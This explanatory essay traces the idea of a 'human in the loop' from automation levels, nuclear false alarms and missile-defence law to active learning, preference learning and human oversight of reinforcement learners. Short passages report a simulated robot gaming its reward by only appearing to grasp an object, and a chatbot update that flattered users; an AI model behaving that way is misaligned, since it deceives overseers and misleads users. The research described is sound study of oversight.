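The best-known description of the ground between manual and automatic control comes from a study of underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the list, and later writers often quote that version. In paraphrase, the two versions are:

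| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it over for the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | It also suggests one, which the person need not follow | It narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | It selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | It suggests one option |
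| 5 | It acts if the person approves | It acts if the person approves |
| 6 | It tells the person in plenty of time to stop the action | It allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | It does the job and always tells the person afterwards | It acts and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | It tells the person only if asked | It tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | It tells the person only if it judges that the person should know | It tells the person only if it decides to |
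| 10 | It decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anybody | It decides everything and ignores the person |

Up to level 4, the person chooses the action. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it. At level 7 the person finds out afterwards, which may help them repair any damage or prevent a repeat but is too late to stop the action.

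The 1978 wording of level 6 gives the person "plenty of time", while the 2000 wording gives only a limited time, which could be an hour or half a second. A system can therefore meet the later definition without giving its operator a real chance to object.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also applied the levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a program might collect and analyse radar data by itself but wait for approval before acting.

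An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, argues that the old debate about keeping pilots and controllers "in the loop" is really about which level of automation to use. Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. The stop button on SUPERMAN supports his view, since it gave the operator more control without making the arm any less automatic. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, treat whether a machine acts "unless halted" as one of many features that matter, along with what information the person has and when it arrives.

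### Ten seconds to object

Suppose a computer controls a valve on a gas main. A sensor reports a sudden loss of pressure, which would mean a burst pipe, and the computer warns that it will close the valve in 10 seconds unless the operator objects. But the sensor has failed, and closing the valve will cut off a town's heating.

The operator needs 15 seconds to understand that the alarm is false. It takes 3 seconds to find the message, 5 to call up the readings from nearby sensors, and 7 to see that all the others are steady. The valve closes at 10 seconds, while the operator is still comparing readings.

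At level 5 the valve would have stayed open, and the operator would have refused permission after 15 seconds. At level 7 it would have closed immediately. For this operator, level 6 has the same result as level 7, only 10 seconds later. The two levels may look different in an inquiry, because the level 6 log will show that a person had the chance to object and didn't.

The operator could press the button after 9 seconds without understanding the alarm. That would save the town's heating in this case, but it would also keep gas flowing if a pipe really had burst. If a few more seconds of leaking gas do little harm, a better design has a "hold" button that stops the countdown while the operator checks. For that alarm, the operator then no longer has a veto with a time limit, because the computer needs the operator's consent to shut off the gas.

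The time an operator needs also varies. If it were spread evenly between 5 and 25 seconds, the average would still be 15. A 10-second window would be long enough in a quarter of cases, and a 20-second window in three quarters. A window under 5 seconds would never be long enough, and its only effect would be to let more gas escape when the pipe really had burst.

Fifteen seconds is not especially slow. Smith allowed a pilot up to 30 seconds to adapt after taking over from an automatic system, and a room of specialists needed more than 15 seconds to deal with the Apollo 11 alarm.

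### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Airliners use both consent and veto, which in the cockpit are called management by consent and management by exception. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of guidelines written at NASA, describes both. Billings defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators", a definition that the National Academies quote.

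Under management by consent, the automation needs approval only for certain steps, such as a new phase of the flight. On many airliners the flight computer calculates where the descent should begin, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude until a pilot sets a lower one. Under management by exception, the same computer may slow the aircraft without a pilot's approval as it nears 10,000 feet, where a speed limit often applies.

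Wilson and colleagues, discussing Billings, note that management by consent keeps the pilot at least partly aware of what the aircraft is doing. But approval can become a habit, and a pilot who turns the dial without thinking adds very little. Management by exception saves work, but the aircraft doesn't count down before it slows. To object in time, the pilot has to know what the computer will do next, and the only reminder may be a small change on a display.

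Requiring the pilot's consent suits the start of a descent because a late response does little harm. The aircraft burns a little more fuel and comes down more steeply. Requiring consent would be useless in the system that keeps some fighters from flying into the ground, since the pilot may be unconscious. That system pulls the aircraft up by itself, and a pilot who is awake can override it.

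## Human decision in missile warning and missile defence

A pilot can speed up again if an airliner's computer slows the aircraft at the wrong moment, but nobody can take back a nuclear attack. Officers and politicians therefore came to insist on human consent for nuclear weapons, though it was only one design option for other machines.

The U.S. Air Force first met the problem with bombers. It wanted them in the air as soon as radar indicated an attack, before Soviet weapons could destroy them on the ground, but it knew that the radar could be wrong. From the late 1950s it used a procedure called positive control, or "fail-safe", which let it launch bombers within minutes of a warning without committing them to an attack. The bombers would fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back there unless they received a coded order to go on. They would also turn back if the radio failed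 or the leaders couldn't decide.

A ballistic missile has no such turning point. Its crew can't recall it, and unlike the test rockets that a range safety officer watches, American missiles on duty carry no explosives for destroying them in flight. Any human decision has to come before the launch, and under a policy of launch on warning, within minutes.

### SAGE

The first large computer system for air defence, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), had more time to respond. It grew out of research at MIT, and its first centre opened in New Jersey in 1958. Radars sent their readings by telephone line to more than twenty centres, each with an IBM computer that weighed about 250 tons. The computer combined the readings into tracks, predicted where each aircraft was going and displayed it on the operators' screens.

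An operator pointed a light gun at a blip to tell the computer to track it as an aircraft. Other operators decided whose aircraft it was, mainly by comparing the track with the flight plans that airlines and air bases had filed. If no flight plan matched, a weapons director could assign a fighter or a missile to it. The computer then calculated an interception course and could steer some fighters by radio through their autopilots until the pilot took over for the attack.

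SAGE therefore combined two of the roles described earlier. The operator with the light gun was a working part of the system, because the computer of the 1950s was bad at telling aircraft from clutter. The weapons director gave consent to the use of weapons, some of which had nuclear warheads. There was time to ask for consent, since a bomber flying at 500 miles an hour takes two hours to cover the last 1,000 miles to its target. Missiles were much faster, and SAGE couldn't track them.

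### Three false alarms

The Air Force built a separate chain of very large radars to detect missiles. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, had been working for only a few days when it raised an alarm on 5 October 1960. The displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence headquarters in Colorado, showed a mass of missiles rising over the horizon. The alarm level climbed to 5, the top of the scale, which was supposed to mean that an attack was 99.9% certain.

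Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack on the United States that day seem unlikely. No missiles landed, and the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Published accounts are vague about the timing, but the officers seem to have begun doubting the alarm within minutes.

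The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. By then the station had sent out many more pulses, and its equipment timed the echo as if it came from the latest one. This made the moon appear to be a few thousand kilometres away, about where missiles would be. Slemon's question, which was not about radar, gave him a reason to distrust the alarm but didn't identify the fault.

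On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and the Pentagon all showed a large Soviet attack. Training data that simulated such an attack had got into the live warning computers. Accounts differ on whether somebody loaded a tape by mistake or data from a test on a spare computer reached the live system. Officers took about six minutes to contact the radar and satellite stations and check the raw readings, which showed no missiles. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

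The people who wrote the training data designed it to look like a real attack, so nobody could have identified it from the display alone. The officers found the error only because they could check the sensors without using the faulty computer. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote afterwards that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

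The third alarm came from a computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the line was working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began turning some of the zeros into twos.

The display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles fired from submarines, then many more. Its duty officers phoned NORAD, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing. The displays there and at the Pentagon also disagreed, and the number of missiles shown kept changing in a way that fitted no plausible attack. The officers concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but by then bomber crews had started their engines and a command aircraft in the Pacific had taken off. The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD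 was running the same equipment to find the cause. Engineers then changed the test messages and added a check for corrupted digits.

Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that one such alarm nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He was about a minute from phoning President Carter when a third caller told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980, though a screen full of twos fits the faulty chip of 1980.

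None of these alarms could have fired a missile by itself. American missiles needed an order from the president, so a launch required human consent, and the officers below only had to stop a false report from producing that order. Some preparations did go ahead, because standing procedures required crews to start before anyone had finished checking the alarm. Human control over those preparations was more like a veto, since they went ahead unless someone stopped them.

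### How often a missile alarm is right

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms in 1980. They found that in the 18 months to June of that year, NORAD had evaluated 147 false readings as possible attacks, and its officers had dismissed thousands of others as routine.

We can now roughly apply the formula from the car brake. Suppose the risk of a Soviet attack was one in a hundred per year, and an attack would have raised one alarm of this kind. There were about 98 such alarms a year, so the chance that any one was real was about 1 in 9,800. A veto would then be the better design only if failing to fire during a real attack did 9,800 times as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake. It's hard to see how it could, since in the first case the country would already be under attack and its submarines could still retaliate later.

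Suppose a second, independent sensor detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. If it shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 200,000. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 1 in 11, which is a serious risk, although most confirmed alarms would still be false.

These figures are only as accurate as the guesses behind them. Most of the 147 readings looked nothing like a mass attack, and a report of hundreds of missiles deserves more weight than a single odd reading. The second sensor also has to be independent, and in 1979 and 1980 the extra displays were not, because they all took their data from NORAD's computers.

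A Soviet satellite system raised a similar alarm in September 1983.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried that an attack would kill the leadership before it could give any order. Their answer was Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. Its rockets would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to any missiles that had survived. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on conversations with Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it.

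In this account, the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis, communications with the leaders had to fail, and sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A small team of officers in a deep bunker would then launch the command rockets. So people had to consent twice, in Moscow before the attack and in the bunker after it.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told American interviewers in the 1990s that designers had also worked out a fully automatic version, with no bunker crew, and that the General Staff had rejected it. Other Soviet officials interviewed at the time described the system as more automatic than Yarynich did, and no public document establishes how automatic it was.

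The accounts also give different reasons for keeping people. One is that the generals did not trust sensors and a computer with the power to start the launch. Yarynich also valued the chance that the officers would refuse, since they might see no point in killing millions more people once their own country had been destroyed. It isn't clear that their orders left them that choice. If their job was only to confirm that three lights were on, they added little judgement to the system. They would also have been working alone, with nobody left to ask where the enemy's leader was.

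Yarynich argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who saw an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. The argument is reasonable, but Perimeter would have worked better if the Soviet Union had told the Americans about it instead of keeping it secret.

The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warning that leads to it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

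### Seconds in the boost phase

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983, put a different decision under time pressure. Its weapons were meant to destroy missiles in flight, preferably in the boost phase, while the engines were still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and easy to see, and it hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys. A Soviet SS-18 could carry ten warheads, so one hit in the first five minutes could remove the need for ten later. In the post-boost phase that follows, the missile's upper section releases the warheads one at a time.

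Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, gave the burn times of several missiles in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), a study for Congress. The engines of an SS-18 burned for about 300 seconds and those of the American MX for about 180. Engineers thought a "fast-burn" missile could finish burning in about 50 seconds.

Detecting the launch and working out where the missile is heading take up part of that time. Suppose this takes 45 seconds, close to what a 2003 American Physical Society study assumed for solid-fuel missiles, and that an officer needs 30 seconds to look at the warning and approve a response.

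| Missile | Engines burn for | Left after tracking | Left after tracking and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 300 s | 255 s | 225 s |
| MX | 180 s | 135 s | 105 s |
| Fast-burn missile | 50 s | 5 s | None |

The time left for flight limits how far away an interceptor can be. One that averages 4 kilometres per second covers 540 kilometres in 135 seconds but only 420 in 105. Losing those 30 seconds shrinks the circle each orbiting interceptor protects to about 60% of its original area, so the defender needs around 65% more interceptors for the same coverage. Against the slower SS-18, the same loss increases the number needed by only about 28%.

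A human decision was possible for the missiles of the 1980s, but it left less time to intercept them. It was impossible for a fast-burn missile, though removing the officer would not have helped much, because an interceptor can travel only 20 kilometres in 5 seconds. Only a beam weapon could have reached a fast-burn missile in time.

The table allows for one approval at the start of an attack. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, and no officer could have approved a separate shot at each of them within a few minutes. In practice, the "human in the loop" of such a system could only be a person who allowed the whole system to start firing.

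In April 1984, officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the defence might have to respond before anybody could reach the president. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, since it would at least be available all the time. Joe Biden, then a senator, asked, "Has anyone told the President that he's out of the decision-making process?" George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied, "I certainly haven't."

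Biden then asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. According to newspaper reports of the hearing, Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, answered that there might be technology to prevent the president from making one. Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the program.

The software was a separate worry. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could ever trust programs of this size that had never run in a real war. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, similarly warned in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Large programs usually become reliable because their users find the faults over years of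 ordinary operation, which a missile shield does not have.

Supporters thought that better design could contain the danger. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed spreading the work over many small computers on satellites and on the ground, so that the failure of one would not disable the rest. This would help if a computer broke or an enemy destroyed it, but it would help less if all the computers ran programs with the same mistake, such as failing to account for the moon.

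Human consent can't repair any of this. An officer can keep a faulty system from firing when there is no attack, but if the attack is real and the software fails, the officer's approval won't make the system work.

### What the law requires

Section 224 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989*, which became law in December 1987, covers command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. It forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support the development of any such system that could start firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The provision does not use the phrase "human in the loop", but it requires a person to consent to firing, and the power to veto it would not be enough.

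The section does not settle Biden's complaint, because an "appropriate level" need not be the president. It requires a decision to "initiate" the firing, which seems to allow one approval for a whole attack. It does not apply to cruise missiles or to the later phases of a missile's flight, when a person has more time to decide. It sets no minimum time for the decision, so an officer who presses a button after one second would comply.

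Section 224 appears to be still in force, although Congress reorganised missile-defence law in December 2024, moving scattered provisions into a new chapter and repealing the old versions. The new chapter, the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*, does not contain the requirement. But the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* still lists Section 224 in a note to another section and does not mark it as repealed, though it marks several neighbouring notes as repealed by the 2024 act. A government compilation dated February 2025 also prints the text in full. Congress therefore seems to have left the section where it was, and a provision in a note is as binding as one with its own number. The evidence is the lack of a recorded repeal, and it is weaker on whether a law passed since the reorganisation has repealed the section.

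A newer provision, section 5516 of Title 10, covers all phases of flight. It allows only missile defences that the armed forces own and operate, and bans paying for interceptions by subscription. It classes the decision to engage a target, including targeting and launch authorisation, as an "inherently governmental function" that only federal officers, employees or members of the armed forces may perform. Federal Budget IQ's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a ban with the same heading as section 5516, numbered section 1653 of that act. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), so section 5516 almost certainly dates from then.

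A literal reading of section 5516 could rule out automatic firing, because a computer is neither an officer nor an employee. But the section's heading and other clauses are about private companies. A court might well conclude that a computer operated by the Space Force carries out a decision the Space Force has already made. The section doesn't specify how long before the shot a person has to decide, or how many shots one decision can cover.

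The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

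The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some supervised systems that defend a base or a vehicle against sudden or very large attacks, provided that they don't select people as targets. A system that defends a whole country probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. The 2023 version added the Pentagon's principles for artificial intelligence and a working group to advise on reviews. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

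### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025. The program, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles in the boost phase, so it raises almost the same problem as SDI did. On 14 September 2026 the program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerated, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation."

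Bharath Gopalaswamy and Daniel Dant, who work in the defence industry and support the program, report the speech in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026). They agree with Guetlein that people can't handle thousands of tracks in the time available. In a large attack, several interceptors could reach each of hundreds of missiles, and each interceptor could be used only once, within a short window. A computer would have to match interceptors to missiles in seconds, with "no time for a human decision on each shot". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and argues in Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) that the command system must make its decisions without any human input.

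In some recent cases, people have also done too little. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that in January 2024 a drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. A month earlier, drones had flown over an air base in Virginia on 17 nights in a row, and nobody there had the authority to act. In missile defence, a city can be destroyed if operators wait for consent that never comes.

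The case for speed is also stronger in missile defence than in a nuclear launch. Firing at a missile that doesn't exist wastes an interceptor, which is much less serious than starting a war. *F* is therefore much smaller while *M* is just as large, so the formula favours automatic firing even when most alarms are false.

But a real rocket can also cause a false alarm. Space agencies and companies launched more than 250 rockets towards orbit in 2024, and from above each looks at first much like a long-range missile. An automatic defence system that fired on one by mistake could destroy another country's satellite or kill its astronauts. In a crisis, that country might take this as the first shot of a war. People make such mistakes too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so the argument for requiring human consent can't assume that a person would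 always decide correctly.

Those who favour consent want a person to have at least some time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law that would guarantee a person five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills. The group argues that with less than a few seconds the operator becomes a rubber stamp. Five seconds is little time, given that the operator of the gas valve needed fifteen to recognise one failed sensor. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts defensive systems that have to act quickly, so it would probably not apply to Golden Dome.

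The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Adam Schiff introduced in June, would place more of the responsibility on the commander. It would require a named commander to have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Weapons that use AI to choose or engage targets would have to stay within a set time, area and group of targets, and break off if they couldn't. As in Norbert Wiener's proposal, people would make the important choices before the machine starts. The bill counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if a human supervises it.

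Gopalaswamy and Dant also want rules written and rehearsed in advance. They compare Guetlein's plan to a slider and ask who moves it, who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without anybody's approval. The comparison is limited, because a mistaken interception destroys something instead of sending people to a shelter.

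The slider may also conflict with Section 224. If an officer moves the slider to automatic after the sensors report an attack, that could count as the affirmative human decision that the law requires. If the officer moves it days earlier, because relations with another country have worsened, the system could later fire at a launch that no person has looked at. The section bans even developing a boost-phase system that would "permit" firing without a human decision, so a lawyer could object to the automatic setting before anybody used it.

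Much would depend on the evidence used to decide when to move the slider. In November 1979, displays in three command posts showed a large attack under way, the situation in which Guetlein's system would use more automation. The officers needed about six minutes to find out that the missiles on the displays came from a training exercise, but a boost-phase defence would have had to fire within the first four or five minutes.

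## Machine learning: the person as teacher, then as a check

A missile officer in the loop decides whether a machine may act. When machine-learning researchers began to study the human part in their own systems in the 1980s, they instead wanted people to label examples correctly, which can be very slow. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take a linguist 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

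### Choosing what to ask

A program may need fewer labels if it picks its own questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a program might put to its "instructor". In one example, the program has to learn which poker hands beat which. In a membership query, the program presents two hands, and the instructor answers whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the program proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value". The instructor either confirms the rule or gives two hands that break it.

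The number of questions a program needs can depend heavily on the kind of question it may ask. Suppose there is a list of a million possible rules. A program that may only propose rules from the list might have to try 999,999 of them. If it may instead propose a rule that classifies each example the way most of the remaining rules do, every counterexample eliminates at least half of them, and 20 questions are enough.

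Angluin noticed that real instructors would struggle with some of this. An expert can't reliably confirm a whole rule, and a program that has to make up its own X-rays may not produce realistic ones. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program learning to read handwriting invented characters for people to label. Many were hybrids that resembled no real letter or digit.

Researchers then had programs choose among real examples. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several learners on the same labels and asking for the label of an example that splits them evenly. If half the possible rules predict yes and half predict no, either answer eliminates half of them, and no yes-or-no question can guarantee more. However, the learners disagree less as they improve, so the program has to look through more examples to find a useful one.

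Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, developed a similar method called selective sampling. They defined a region of uncertainty, which contains every example that two rules can classify differently while both fitting all the labels so far. A label from outside this region adds no information. To approximate the region, they trained one neural network to give as few positive classifications as the labels allowed and another to give as many as possible, and requested labels only where the two disagreed.

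They also tried a simpler method, requesting labels wherever a single network's output was uncertain, and it could fail badly. In one test, the program had to learn the outlines of two separate triangles. When the first random examples missed one triangle, the network classified that area as empty with high confidence, so the program never requested labels there. Selective sampling did better, though its advantage varied. On an electricity grid safety problem, it cut the error from 4.82% to 4.21% with 2,500 examples.

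### Ten labels or a thousand

Suppose a grower sorts tomatoes from photographs. A program gives each tomato a redness score between 0 and 1. The grower calls every tomato above a certain score ripe, but doesn't know what that score is. It is 0.637, and the program has to find it to within 0.001.

If the program can choose which tomatoes the grower labels, it starts with one that scores 0.5. The grower calls it unripe, so the threshold must be higher. The next tomato, at 0.75, is ripe, and the one after that, at 0.625, is unripe. Each label halves the range in which the threshold could lie. After ten labels the range is 1/1,024 wide and runs from about 0.6367 to 0.6377.

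If the grower labels random tomatoes instead, most are far from the threshold and add nothing. After 1,000 labels, the nearest labelled tomato on each side is on average about 0.001 from the threshold. To be 95% sure of having a labelled tomato within 0.001 above the threshold, the grower would need to label about 3,000.

Finding a threshold to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen labels or about 1/ε random ones. Halving the permitted error therefore requires one more chosen label or twice as many random ones.

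The saving depends on what the program has to learn. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that it can vanish when the program must learn an interval instead of a single threshold. Suppose the grower wants only pink tomatoes, which lie between two redness scores. If pink covers a quarter of the range, a few random labels will turn up a pink tomato, and the program can then find each edge with about ten more. If pink covers only a thousandth of the range, the program may need hundreds of labels to find the first pink tomato, however it chooses which tomatoes to ask about.

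The example also assumes the grower never makes a mistake. If the grower wrongly calls the first tomato ripe, the program looks only below 0.5, and nine correct answers then lead it to a threshold of almost exactly 0.5. One wrong label among 1,000 random ones would do little harm, as long as the program picks the threshold that fits the most labels. Active learning also makes mistakes more likely, because it selects the tomatoes closest to the threshold, which are the hardest to judge.

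### Uncertainty sampling

The version that spread most widely needs only one classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes and estimates how sure it is. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called it uncertainty sampling. It works like this:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabelled example, the probability that the example belongs to the class.
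3. Select the few examples whose probability is closest to 0.5.
4. Have a person label them.
5. Train a new classifier on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the person stops.

Lewis and Gale tested it on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, using ten topics that each covered fewer than one headline in 200. Labelling headlines at random is nearly useless for rare topics. If one headline in 1,000 is about savings bonds, a random sample of 500 will often include none. The program started with three labelled headlines on the topic and received four more labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999.

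The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a topic's headlines that the classifier found with the share of its picks that were right. The middle column gives the scores for an alternative method that selects the headlines most likely to be on the topic.

| Topic | 999 labels, least certain headlines | 999 labels, likeliest headlines | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box office | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
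| Burma | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Bonds | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quayle | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Tickertalk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In most cases fewer than 1,000 chosen labels did as well as 100,000 or more random ones, and in some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels. That figure probably overstates the method's advantage. For six of the ten topics, the program did better with 999 labels than with the full set that contained them, so it was making poor use of large amounts of data. Lewis and Gale suspected that it kept too many words as clues. They also had no good way to tell the person when to stop labelling, because the chosen labels were not a random sample and so could not give a fair estimate of accuracy.

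Active learning needs a source of right answers, most commonly a person, but no person labelled anything during this experiment. The program looked up each answer in keywords that the news agency had already attached. These were not always sensible. For example, the "bonds" topic included an obituary of James Bond, an ornithologist. In the experiments by Cohn and colleagues, the answers came from geometry and from equations. Settles describes a laboratory robot that gets its labels by testing whether yeast grows.

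### From search results to preferences

Search programs had used people as teachers for longer. In relevance feedback, the user marks which results are useful, and the program searches again for more like them. This method, shown in the middle column of the table, makes a weaker classifier but suits somebody who wants good results now.

In *Relevance Feedback*, Rui, Huang and colleagues brought the technique to image search in the late 1990s. If a user looking for sunsets marks four pictures as good, and they have similar colours but very different shapes, the program gives more weight to colour and less to shape in the next search, without the user having to set the weights by hand.

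Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen called this kind of exchange interactive machine learning in a 2003 paper. Their tool, Crayons, helped designers build programs that recognise things in camera images. To train a program to find a hand, the designer painted over some skin and some background. Within seconds the tool trained a classifier and coloured the image to show the results, and the designer painted over the mistakes. Unlike in active learning, where the program selects the examples, the designer chose them after seeing where the classifier went wrong.

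Some goals are hard to teach even this way, because nobody can easily demonstrate or define them. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human preferences instead. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred clips higher scores. If clips A and B have total scores R_A and R_B, the model predicts

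probability that the person prefers A = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

A lead of 1 point thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score, and the person compared clips of its new behaviour. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This is query by committee again, although it made the results worse on some tasks.

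The person can only reward what they can see. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Preference learning became a standard stage of chatbot training after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. In 2026, developers also use AI models to compare answers according to written principles, and for mathematics and programming they rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. People still write the principles and supply some of the comparisons.

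Users have become teachers too, often without thinking about it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people, and concluded that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had contributed. The users whose clicks helped shape the model had no say in whether OpenAI released it.

### Where machine learning got the phrase

The early papers on active learning call the person an instructor, a teacher or an oracle. They don't use the phrase "human in the loop", and they build on learning theory, statistics, physics and information retrieval. Part of the statistics has a military origin, though that doesn't explain where the phrase came from. Lewis and Gale class their method as sequential sampling, in which earlier results determine what to examine next, and Abraham Wald had worked out much of the theory in 1943 for testing munitions.

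The oldest use of the phrase found in a field close to machine learning is in image search. *Image Retrieval* (Rui, Huang and Chang, 1999), a survey of that field, has a section headed "Human in the Loop" that describes the person as an indispensable part of the system. Its examples are image-search programs, not aircraft or weapons.

In 2010 Steve Branson and colleagues used the phrase in the title of a paper, *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*. Their program identified birds with the help of a person who answered simple questions, for instance about the colour of the belly. The person mainly supplied details that the computer couldn't make out, rather than teaching it or checking its answers.

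Wide use came later still. For *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) searched for papers since 1990 that contained both terms, but the representative works on data processing that they list all date from 2015 or later. They considered their survey the first of its kind for machine learning and noted that much of the earlier review work took the perspective of hardware and robotics.

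*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) does connect the two traditions, tracing the idea from Sheridan's supervisory control to the design of computer interfaces and then to machine learning. But this history was written afterwards and gives no example of a machine-learning paper from the 1990s that took the phrase from control engineers.

The borrowing described in the usual origin story is therefore undocumented. The methods developed separately in the late 1980s and 1990s, and most machine-learning researchers adopted the phrase only after 2010. They may still have picked it up indirectly, because by then "in the loop" was ordinary engineering language, available to anyone who wanted a name for a person inside a feedback cycle.

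### Stopping a program that is still learning

Around 2016, machine-learning researchers also began to study people whose job was to stop a program. The need arose in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, so it normally finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders and colleagues had a person supervise a program as it learned to play three Atari games. The person saw each action before it took effect and could replace a disastrous one with a safe one. When this happened, the program received a penalty. A second network, the blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over after about four hours of human oversight.

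| Game | What the person blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle to the very bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own shelters | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from about 50 to about 1 per 10,000 frames |

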